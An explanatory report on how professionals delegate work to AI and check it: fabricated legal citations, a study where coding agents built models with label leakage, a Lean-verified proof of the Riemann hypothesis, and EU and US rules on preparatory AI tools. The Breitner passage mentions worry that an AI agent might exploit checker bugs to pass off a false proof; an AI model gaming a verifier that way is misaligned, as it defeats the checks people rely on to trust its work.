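Charlotin's database shows that courts keep receiving false authorities from people who trusted AI, but it can't show how often AI-assisted legal work goes wrong, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents one year and 1% contain an invented case. If they file 50,000 the next year and the error rate halves, the number of bad filings still rises from 100 to 250.

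Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total in the database at 712 decisions, about 90% of them written in 2025. Growth in the database until 2025 could have come from more use of AI, worse checking, closer attention from judges, or all of these, so it doesn't show that AI became many times less reliable during that year.

The number of cases has recently started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

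The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin finds some cases late. The database grew by 879 cases between May 17 and November 23, but the quarterly figures suggest only about 710 decisions from that period, so the other 170 or so were presumably older. Late additions on that scale could close the gap of 86 cases between the first and third quarters. Courts also take time to respond, so a decision in September may concern a document from the spring.

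The database contains only errors that someone noticed and a court wrote about, which matters most when comparing kinds of error. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that fabricated citations were the most common type, but they are the easiest to prove. A misread precedent can pass for a weak argument or an ordinary human mistake. If AI tools now invent fewer cases but misread just as many, the database's count will fall faster than the actual number of errors.

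The number of known cases varies by source. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases. UNC Law Library found 889 on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw, using the warnings that the databases attach to such decisions.

In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which reached 100 entries in October. Lee stresses in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that it includes suspected and disputed errors. Another search, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). That search also covered other problems, such as a police officer who used Microsoft's Copilot to write a tear-jerking victim statement.

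These totals also mix professionals with people who have no legal training. In Lee's list, 64% of entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers or their firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. People who can't afford a lawyer may have no better source than a free chatbot and no way to evaluate its answer. Their mistakes are weak evidence about selective trust among professionals, who are trained and obliged to check.

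Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers only lawyers, in 114 US cases up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, 90% were solo practices or firms with at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less because they have fewer staff. But they also make up much of the profession, so the 90% figure doesn't show how much more likely they are than large firms to make these errors.

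Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. Of those 34, ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Lexis's in three. Some lawyers had used several tools, so the invented cases did not necessarily come from the legal products. But some lawyers who subscribed to a legal database still didn't look up every case.

### Why lawyers skipped a cheap check

Under the checking rule set out earlier, looking up each case is well worth a lawyer's time. This makes skipping the lookup harder to explain than following a wrong diagnosis, which may take an expert to recognise.

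Pfefferkorn found many cases in which the lawyer had not understood that AI could produce false results, and so did not know to check. This was more plausible in 2023 than it is now that 83% of lawyers in the LexisNexis survey say they are worried about inaccurate output. Lawyers could still fail to realize they need to check when an AI answer appears in a familiar search page, as reportedly happened at the CPS.

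Lawyers who knew the risk may have been short of time. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads, illness, caring duties and a lack of support staff, particularly in small firms. AI appeals to overworked lawyers because it saves time, but checking its output uses up some of the time saved. A long brief may cite dozens of cases, so even quick checks add up.

Others may have thought that someone else had checked, since a brief can pass from a junior lawyer to a partner and then to another firm. In the extradition case, several people handled the false authorities. In the child's case, a chief prosecutor confirmed a decision whose record cited *R v J* three times. In the Paragon survey, 41% of respondents said mandatory human sign-off would increase their confidence in AI, but sign-off provides little protection if the person signing reviews the conclusion and not the sources.

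AI output that cites false authorities also lacks the usual signs of careless work. In *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, Lee notes that the output can include case names, citations and confident statements of principle, so a false one can pass unnoticed unless someone checks every authority. A lawyer who has checked many AI references and found them all correct may start to skip this step, usually without consequence.

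The lawyers in *Mata* made a check of sorts when they produced copies of the decisions, but they got the copies from ChatGPT. Asking the same system to confirm its answer can produce more invented text. A useful check has to use an independent source, such as the court's records.

Incentives probably contribute too. A lawyer who skips the check saves time, while a false citation harms the client, the other side and the court. One judge, quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), complained that fabricated citations had taken up "excessive time" while other litigants waited years for a decision. A lawyer who expects neither the court nor the opponent to look up the case has even less reason to check it.

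None of this evidence shows which explanation matters most. Many of the accounts come from lawyers facing punishment, who have good reason to emphasise workload or a colleague's mistake. No one has compared these lawyers with equally busy ones who used the same tools and checked the output.

Courts have responded by making the duty to check citations explicit. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filings to include verification that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A proposal in Texas goes further and would require anyone signing a filing to state that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. But the CPS already required human checks, and its prosecutor still cited a case that did not exist. Courts could instead run every citation through an automatic lookup before accepting a document. This would catch most invented cases even when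 a lawyer forgot to check, but it would not catch misread ones.

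## Scientists and software engineers: delegating what is easy to check

Scientists draw a similar line to doctors and lawyers, and many of them explain it by the effort of checking AI's work. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reports on interviews of 10 to 15 minutes that Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, held with 1,250 professionals. The 125 scientists among them mainly used AI for literature review, coding and writing, but not for core research such as generating hypotheses and designing experiments. Trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of their interviews, while the technical limits of current AI came up in 27%.

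Of the 125 scientists, 91% wanted more AI help with their research, and a majority wanted it throughout, including criticism of their experimental designs. Most of them therefore don't seem to have been protecting their own role from AI.

The difference between retrieval and judgment only partly explains what these professionals delegated to AI. Writing analysis code involves many small judgments, but a scientist can run the code and see whether it works. Gathering and summarising information is retrieval, but an economist who wanted AI to do this for funding applications said, "I just can't rely on it not hallucinating".

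Several interviewees said that checking used up the time AI was supposed to save. An information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail "kind of defeats the purpose" of using an AI agent. A mathematician found that, with verification included, the work took about as long as it would have without AI. In the terms used earlier, the time needed for checking, c, was almost as long as w, the time the work takes without AI. If a calculation takes an hour by hand, and an AI version takes 5 minutes to request and 55 to verify, the scientist saves no time.

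This can't be true of all scientific work. *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They also reported a substantial need to verify its output. Presumably they save time where checking is quick, or where they don't check everything.

Some of the interviewees' reasons had little to do with trust. A microbiologist described a bacterial strain that needed attention when the cells turned certain colours. People had to see these colours to understand them, and seldom wrote them down. A mechanical engineer said that AI was good at designing experiments but that budgets and a shortage of specimens often ruled out the ideal design.

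Anthropic sells AI to scientists, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that they want more of it, though the 79% figure does not make its products look good. The company recruited the interviewees through crowdwork platforms, whose users may be unusually comfortable with technology. The interviewees also knew that an AI was asking them about AI.

### What people describe and what their chats contain

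People seem to collaborate with AI less than they say they do. In the wider set of interviews, 65% of participants said AI's main role was to collaborate with them, and 35% said it mostly did tasks for them. Anthropic's separate analysis of conversations with Claude classed 47% of tasks as collaboration and 49% as automation.

Anthropic offers five possible explanations. The interviewees may differ from typical Claude users, or may use other companies' AI for different tasks. They may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, which would make a conversation look more automated than the work was. Their accounts may be inaccurate, or they may experience their use as more collaborative than it looks from outside.

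The first figure is also a share of people, while the second is a share of tasks. Suppose 65 people each collaborate with AI on four tasks a week, and 35 people each hand eight over to it. Then 260 of the 540 tasks, or 48%, are collaborative, even though everyone has described their own habits correctly. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people misjudge themselves.

Interviews with 125 people in creative jobs provide more direct evidence. All the interviewees wanted to stay in control of their work, but many acknowledged moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One musician hated to admit that a plugin "has most of the control".

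Newer chat records suggest that scientists also involve AI in judgment more than the 2025 interviews implied. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages, much as the interviews would suggest. But 68% of the scientists had also used ChatGPT to develop research ideas, according to OpenAI's summary of the paper.

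Scientists exploring a new direction often asked ChatGPT what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked for help refining or evaluating it. The interviews and messages come from different scientists, a year apart, so the contrast between the two sources doesn't show whether habits changed or interviewees understated their use.

On average, the scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This looks like sensible checking, but the messages don't record how often they opened a cited paper or ran the code afterwards, and OpenAI was studying its own product.

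Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists use Claude most for work it already does well, not for the problems they say are hardest.

### What Anthropic's engineers hand over

Software is often easy to check because an engineer can run the code, and an automatic test may show within seconds whether it gives the expected result. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it.

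The engineers tended to hand over work that was easy to verify, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. One praised Claude for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort", which is the same comparison of c with w. They kept high-level planning for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. These are much harder to test. A test can show that a function returns the right number, but a poor design may cause no trouble until another engineer tries to extend the program a year later.

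Respondents considered more than ease of checking. They said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed, and one was less likely to use it for more exciting tasks. Some engineers also delegated work in areas they knew little about, as long as the problem seemed simple. That is riskier than it sounds, because recognising that a problem is simple takes some knowledge. A security engineer recalled a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and someone with less experience might have missed the danger.

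Anthropic also analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its programming tool. Design and planning rose from 1.0% of use in February 2025 to 9.9% in August, so engineers were giving Claude some of this work. They may still have made the final decisions, and several said the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept was shifting. Some worried that they were losing practice in the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude.

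The respondents were answering questions about their employer's main product, and their answers were not anonymous. Anthropic acknowledges that respondents may have overstated Claude's benefits, and that people with strong views were probably more likely to respond. These biases matter most for the estimate that Claude made them 50% more productive, and less for what they chose to delegate, since saying they could fully hand over only a small part of their work does not make the product look better.

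### A model that predicts its own definition

Running code is a poor check when the code can run without errors and still give a meaningless answer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, watched 20 professionals think aloud as they worked on such a problem. The participants, all from one large technology company, were five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers.

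Each participant had 30 minutes to build a prototype that predicted which employees would leave a company. They used GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, in agent mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, which gave applicants several days and did not allow AI.

The data described how employees worked, including their hours in meetings and on email, but did not record who had left. A model normally learns from past examples with a known outcome, called the label. The written instructions stated that the label was missing and that participants would have to construct or simulate it.

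If someone just pasted in the instructions, the agent tended to build the label from certain columns of the data and then use the same columns to predict it. This is label leakage, where the model's inputs include information that determines the answer. Suppose the agent marks everyone with more than 25 hours of meetings and 10 hours of email a week as having left. A model given both figures will quickly learn this rule and score close to 100% without learning anything about why people leave.

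In the researchers' own trials, such models had a reported accuracy of about 90% or more, which would normally look like success. A more careful prototype could simulate departures using information hidden from the model, and include a note that the score is not evidence about real employees.

Participants submitted 20 notebooks, of which 15 presented a trained model. Eleven of those 15 contained label leakage, and none of the participants who made them noticed. Ma and colleagues classed participants as experts or novices based on self-reported data science experience. Leakage affected four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices who had trained a model. Only two participants, both experienced data scientists, recognised or deliberately avoided it.

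Asking AI to check the work didn't help. One participant had agents criticise each other, and another asked the agent whether the prototype met all the requirements. Both ended up with complete notebooks, but neither found the leakage. The researchers' own AI grading aid, which used a different company's model, sometimes missed it too. Two human graders corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on this point.

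### Finishing the work and understanding it

The graders scored each notebook for completeness (having all the required parts) and validity (avoiding basic mistakes such as leakage). The table shows average scores for different ways of working, excluding one participant who refused to start building.

| How participants worked | People | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the building to the agent | 13 | 68% | 52% |
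| Steered the agent step by step | 6 | 27% | 62% |
| Reviewed only the surface of the result | 9 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked questions about the result | 6 | 46% | 53% |
| Reviewed the result critically | 4 | 16% | 62% |

People who delegated more finished more of the work but understood it less. Ma and colleagues rated each person's involvement on a five-point scale, and higher involvement correlated with lower completeness (−0.59) and better understanding of the work (0.73). Two designers produced complete notebooks but could not explain how their models worked and did not realise that the label was missing.

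Ma and colleagues also report that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is weaker. A ten-point difference between such small groups could easily be due to chance. The difference in validity between participants who understood their work well and those who did not, 62% against 51%, was not statistically significant. The validity score also favours people who worked slowly, because it covers only the steps a person reached. Someone who never trained a model, for example, couldn't lose points for leakage.

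The short time limit probably made the trade-off more severe too. With several days, as in the original test, the careful participants might have finished their notebooks, and the others might have gone back to look for mistakes.

Experts did not always work carefully. One gave the whole task to three agents, did not look at their intermediate steps, and ran out of time before reviewing the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," this participant explained.

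Participants who had said beforehand that they trusted AI and were comfortable delegating to it felt more confident in their results afterwards (correlation 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53), but their notebooks were not significantly more complete or valid. With only 20 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest link in either direction. Ma and colleagues cite a similar mismatch in earlier research by Becker and colleagues, in which software developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 20%.

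Participants' accounts of how they delegated were also unreliable. Before the session, they rated how involved they usually were in work with AI, on the same five-point scale. The 12 novices rated themselves an average of 1.08 points higher than the researchers later rated them, and none rated themselves lower. One designer claimed to lead the work but sent the agent only two prompts. The experts' average rating almost exactly matched the researchers', but only because their overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

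Participants may have described their usual work accurately and then behaved differently on an unfamiliar task. One designer, who distrusted AI but felt there was no alternative, said, "I don't know how to do this and so I feel uncomfortable asking AI."

The study also tested how well people check work when they aren't using AI. Participants reviewed a flawed analysis of how employees used Copilot, and 70% noticed that it wrongly excluded everyone who had not adopted the tool, a mistake visible in the text. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the correlations were close to zero, such as −0.005. To catch this, a reader had to compare the claim with the numbers, much as a lawyer has to read a cited case to see whether it supports the argument.

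Microsoft, which owns Copilot, funded the research, but the results do little to promote the product. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. A newer model might not make this particular mistake, but its users could still miss others like it.

### A proof that nobody had to take on trust

Mathematics lets us separate how easy work is to check from what type of task it is, because a computer can now check some of the field's most difficult research. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value.

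Mathematicians had good reason to be sceptical. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge had posted only a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read in a day. Yet the next day, the people who maintain the software declared "full confidence" in the proof (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

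The code is in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel does the checking. The Lean community confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
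2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers written in different programming languages.

Outsiders could check the proof themselves. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running it through Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel on his university's computers, and neither reported an error. Anthropic has at least as much at stake in this result as in its interviews with scientists, but nobody has to rely on the company's account of it.

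A calculation with invented numbers shows why the poor record of earlier claims stopped mattering. Suppose only 1 in 1,000 claimed proofs is right, and a check accepts every correct proof. If the check also accepts 1 in 10 wrong proofs, as a hurried human reader might, only about 1% of the accepted proofs are right. If it accepts only 1 in a million wrong proofs, 99.9% of the accepted proofs are right. With a check that good, mathematicians can accept the proof without trusting either Claude or the person who used it.

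The checkers can contain mistakes too. Breitner, who wrote one of them, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI helped people find a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026. Some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had not seen one try without being asked to. Breitner responded by building a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

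### What a person still has to check

Even a perfect checker shows only that a proof establishes its formal statement, so someone has to confirm that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

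An expert would spot this quickly, but other statements are much harder to read. A formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, the post's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the most intricate definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because experts had already agreed on the wording.

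Readers can also assume that a computer has checked more than it has. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code in about 38 of those did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper could easily have thought so.

How easy a task is to check can also change while the task stays the same. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years to write. In 2026 Anthropic's AI translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Work that once took far too much effort to check by computer can now be checked that way, at least in mathematics, where a proof either follows from the rules or does not. The participants in the think-aloud study could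 not have used such rules to discover that their model was predicting its own definition of leaving.

### Choosing what is worth proving

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof before they understood it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to it with the help of several AI systems, but the guide still rests on 13 hypotheses that it does not fully prove and takes some results directly from the Lean code. For many mathematicians, understanding is the main purpose of a proof. In the September declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. They feared that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could damage the field.

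Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees. In his reply in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb, and mathematicians have worked together to interpret them. He says they could do the same with proofs from AI.

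This answers part of the objection, since people can study a proof after accepting it. But they have to choose a problem before they know what the work will produce. Nobody needed to make that choice for the Riemann hypothesis, which had been famous for generations. For a new question, no program can check whether the answer will matter, and experts may disagree about it for decades.

Many scientists now ask AI to suggest research directions. But suggestions are much quicker to produce than to test, and the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A researcher who spends five years on one suggestion may learn whether it was worthwhile, but will probably never learn where the rejected ones would have led.

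## Rules that separate preparing a decision from making it

Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States distinguish, much as the professions do, between software that only prepares a decision and software that recommends or makes one, and they generally impose lighter duties for the first kind. The test under the EU's AI Act is what the provider intends the system to do. Under EU data protection law, it is whether a person really takes part in the decision, and under US medical software law, it is whether a clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation. Each test rests on a different assumption about how well people can check a machine's work.

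### The EU exemption for preparatory tools

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows "high-risk" systems but sets extra requirements for them, such as risk management and accuracy. A system can count as high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also count as high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses in eight areas, including employment, credit, policing and the courts.

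Article 6(3) lets some Annex III systems out again. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, lists four grounds, any one of which is enough:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
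4. It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database.

The drafters justify the lighter duties in recital 53 of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They describe the possible impact of preparatory output on the later assessment as "very low", and give indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory work. If software sorts the post at a benefits office and an official then reads every application, the official still does all the assessing. Applying the full set of duties to the sorting software would cost a lot and protect few people.

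This reasoning assumes that the software's output matters too little to need much checking by the official. This assumption is reasonable for converting files or removing duplicates, but less so for searching, because an official can't weigh a document that the search missed.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address part of this problem by interpreting the exemption narrowly. Software for visa officials may scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It no longer performs a narrow procedural task if it hides documents, labels them "useful" or "less useful", or ranks them in a way that evaluates them. A preparatory tool may show an official the legal provisions on a benefit, but may not recommend what to do about a particular claim.

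A provider can't qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3) just by requiring a human to review the output. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. It therefore does little to help a provider's case that professionals make the final decision, although professionals often defend their use of AI this way.

Providers also can't avoid high-risk classification by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. Under the draft, parts that together materially influence a decision about someone count as one system, including when AI agents work through linked steps. Many AI assistants now find documents, summarise them and propose an answer in one go. In an Annex III area, such an assistant could be high-risk even if its search function on its own would qualify for the exemption.

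Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. In one of the draft's examples, a company uses AI to find hiring decisions that depart from its usual pattern. This use would normally fit the third ground, but the system also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk. Simply sorting people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgment about them.

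The exemption applies only to systems listed in Annex III, so medical devices that are high-risk under the product route can't use it, even if their task is only preparatory.

### When legal research becomes high-risk

Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the facts and law of a case, or apply the law to the facts. Read literally, this puts legal research, the use of AI that US federal judges reported most often, in the same class as help with the ruling itself. But the European Commission reads "researching and interpreting" as excluding "the mere retrieval of information". The table shows how its draft would treat several tools for courts.

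| What the AI does for a court | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Outside the high-risk use |
| Builds a chronology of events from the evidence | Outside the high-risk use |
| Searches a public case database in natural language and summarises decisions | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |
| Compares a judge's draft with the file and points out factual questions it doesn't address | Exempt as improving completed work |
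| Analyses the facts of a case to select precedents and suggest how they apply | High-risk |
| Drafts a judgment | High-risk |

A system counts as a high-risk tool rather than a search engine if it analyses the facts of the judge's case. A judge who searches for "family maintenance" is using a search engine, but one who pastes in the parties' submissions and receives a list of relevant precedents is getting help with interpretation. The distinction is sensible because choosing precedents to fit the facts takes legal judgment. But a chatbot can do both from the same text box, so its provider may find it hard to keep the product in one category.

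Summaries are harder to classify. Under the draft, a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarises the text is likely to be high-risk, but the public database that summarises decisions and search results is exempt. This may be because the database doesn't tailor its summaries to a pending case. Either kind of summary could still mislead a judge if it misstates what a court decided. Natural-language search also has to order its results, although ranking counts against an exemption elsewhere in the draft.

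Speech-to-text software also falls outside the high-risk use. The European Commission accepts that transcript errors may affect people's fundamental rights, but it classifies the software by its purpose, which is technical. The classification could change if AI then summarised the key arguments. This distinction seems right, because a judge can check a doubtful sentence against the recording but may have to go through the whole hearing to find an argument missing from a summary.

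The case for exemption is stronger for the tool that checks a judge's draft, because the judge has already reached a view and can quickly look in the file to see whether the draft missed something. The exemption doesn't cover a tool that assesses a witness's credibility or suggests how to answer the factual question.

This part of Annex III does not cover research tools for lawyers, because lawyers act for their clients and not on behalf of the court. Citations invented by these tools still reach judges, but the Act leaves that problem to the courts' own rules.

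None of these readings is final. The Act set a deadline of February 2, 2026 for the guidelines, but the Commission published its draft on May 19 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, expects national authorities to follow the guidelines but notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

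### What Article 14 requires of human oversight

People must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. *Article 14*, in the same European Commission online edition of the Act, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to understand their capacities and limitations, monitor them for problems and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. The drafters evidently recognised that a person in charge may not check carefully, and that people can over-rely on information as well as on advice.

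Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, however. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained to question AI output, but its errors still misled many of them. Overseers also need the time and knowledge to find an error.

Institutions that use high-risk systems also have a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Judges-in-the-loop?* points out that courts may give this role to the judges who use the system. They would review each output and decide whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. Judges have the legal knowledge for this work, but a judge who had come to rely too much on the system would be responsible for noticing that overreliance.

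Traditional compliance testing also can't easily deal with the requirement that oversight be effective, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An inspector can confirm that a system displays a warning and lets the user reject its output. But checking whether users reject the right outputs requires cases with known answers, which are scarce in much of what courts decide.

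These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, postponed their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but public authorities' systems must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A court could therefore use an older research tool for several more years before Article 14 applies to it.

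The lawmakers gave late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The 2026 amendments left Articles 6(3) and 14 unchanged but reduced the information that providers must register for exempt systems. They also weakened a separate duty on staff training. Organisations once had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). This change could matter most for exempt tools, whose users don't have the extra protection of Article 14.

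### When a credit score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives human involvement much more weight. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

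Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, on the assumption that a person who takes part in a decision can change it. If a bank employee properly considers an application and refuses the loan, the article doesn't apply to that refusal. But companies that want to avoid the rule can divide the work. One calculates a score, another has an employee approve the result, and neither appears to have made a solely automated decision.

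In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the credit scores that SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplies to lenders. The scores estimate how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

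According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court reasoned that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and that treating the score as only a "preparatory act" would have risked opening a way around Article 22. It would also have left applicants without an explanation because, according to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the logic behind the score and the bank didn't have that information.

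Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, not just the lender, now has to comply with Article 22. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it themselves.

The judgment depends on how lenders use a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal analysis site, points out that the court relied on the German court's factual description of that use. The same score might therefore count as a decision at a bank that follows it almost automatically, but as one input among several at a bank that gives it little weight. The court considered how much lenders relied on the score, while the AI Act's rules depend on the task the provider intended.

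A rule based on reliance makes it harder to disguise a decision as preparation, but reliance is also harder to prove. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may never look beyond the score, or they may read every file carefully and reach the same result because the score is usually right. To tell the difference, a court would need to know what staff did when the score was wrong. The rule also makes the credit agency's compliance depend on how the lenders that use its scores behave.

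It isn't clear how far the judgment extends beyond credit. A hospital that almost always follows an automated score when choosing which patients to treat first looks similar to the bank. A judge who relies heavily on a list of precedents is in a different position, because the list doesn't evaluate a person using their data. The AI Act has much the same effect on credit scores, through a different rule. Evaluating someone's creditworthiness is an Annex III use and normally involves profiling, so the provider can't claim that the score is merely preparatory.

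The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, which lawmakers were still negotiating when White & Case wrote about them in mid-2026.

### US software whose reasons a clinician can review

The US rule comes closest to using checkability as the test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some software as medical devices, but Congress has exempted clinical decision support software that meets four criteria. The first two concern the data the software handles. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the other two. The software must support a health professional or provide recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Its purpose must also include letting the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional isn't meant to rely primarily on them.

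The US exemption therefore covers some judgment tasks. The research-training provider CITI Program gives drug-interaction alerts and lists of possible diagnoses or treatments as typical examples. An equivalent tool that recommended a decision in a particular case would not count as preparatory under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act. The US rule allows the recommendation because a doctor should be able to test it.

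That expectation is reasonable for a drug-interaction alert, where a doctor can look up the two drugs. It is less reasonable when the evidence is complicated, since the dermatologists in the CORA experiment often followed wrong advice when they thought a source supported it. The fourth criterion also concerns what the software is meant to enable, and doctors may have everything they need for a review and still not do one.

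The FDA's 2022 guidance interpreted the third criterion in a way that guarded against some of these problems. On January 6, 2026, the agency replaced the guidance with a more permissive version.

| Feature of the software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a single recommendation | Not exempt | FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria |
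| Gives a risk score | Not exempt | No longer strictly excluded |
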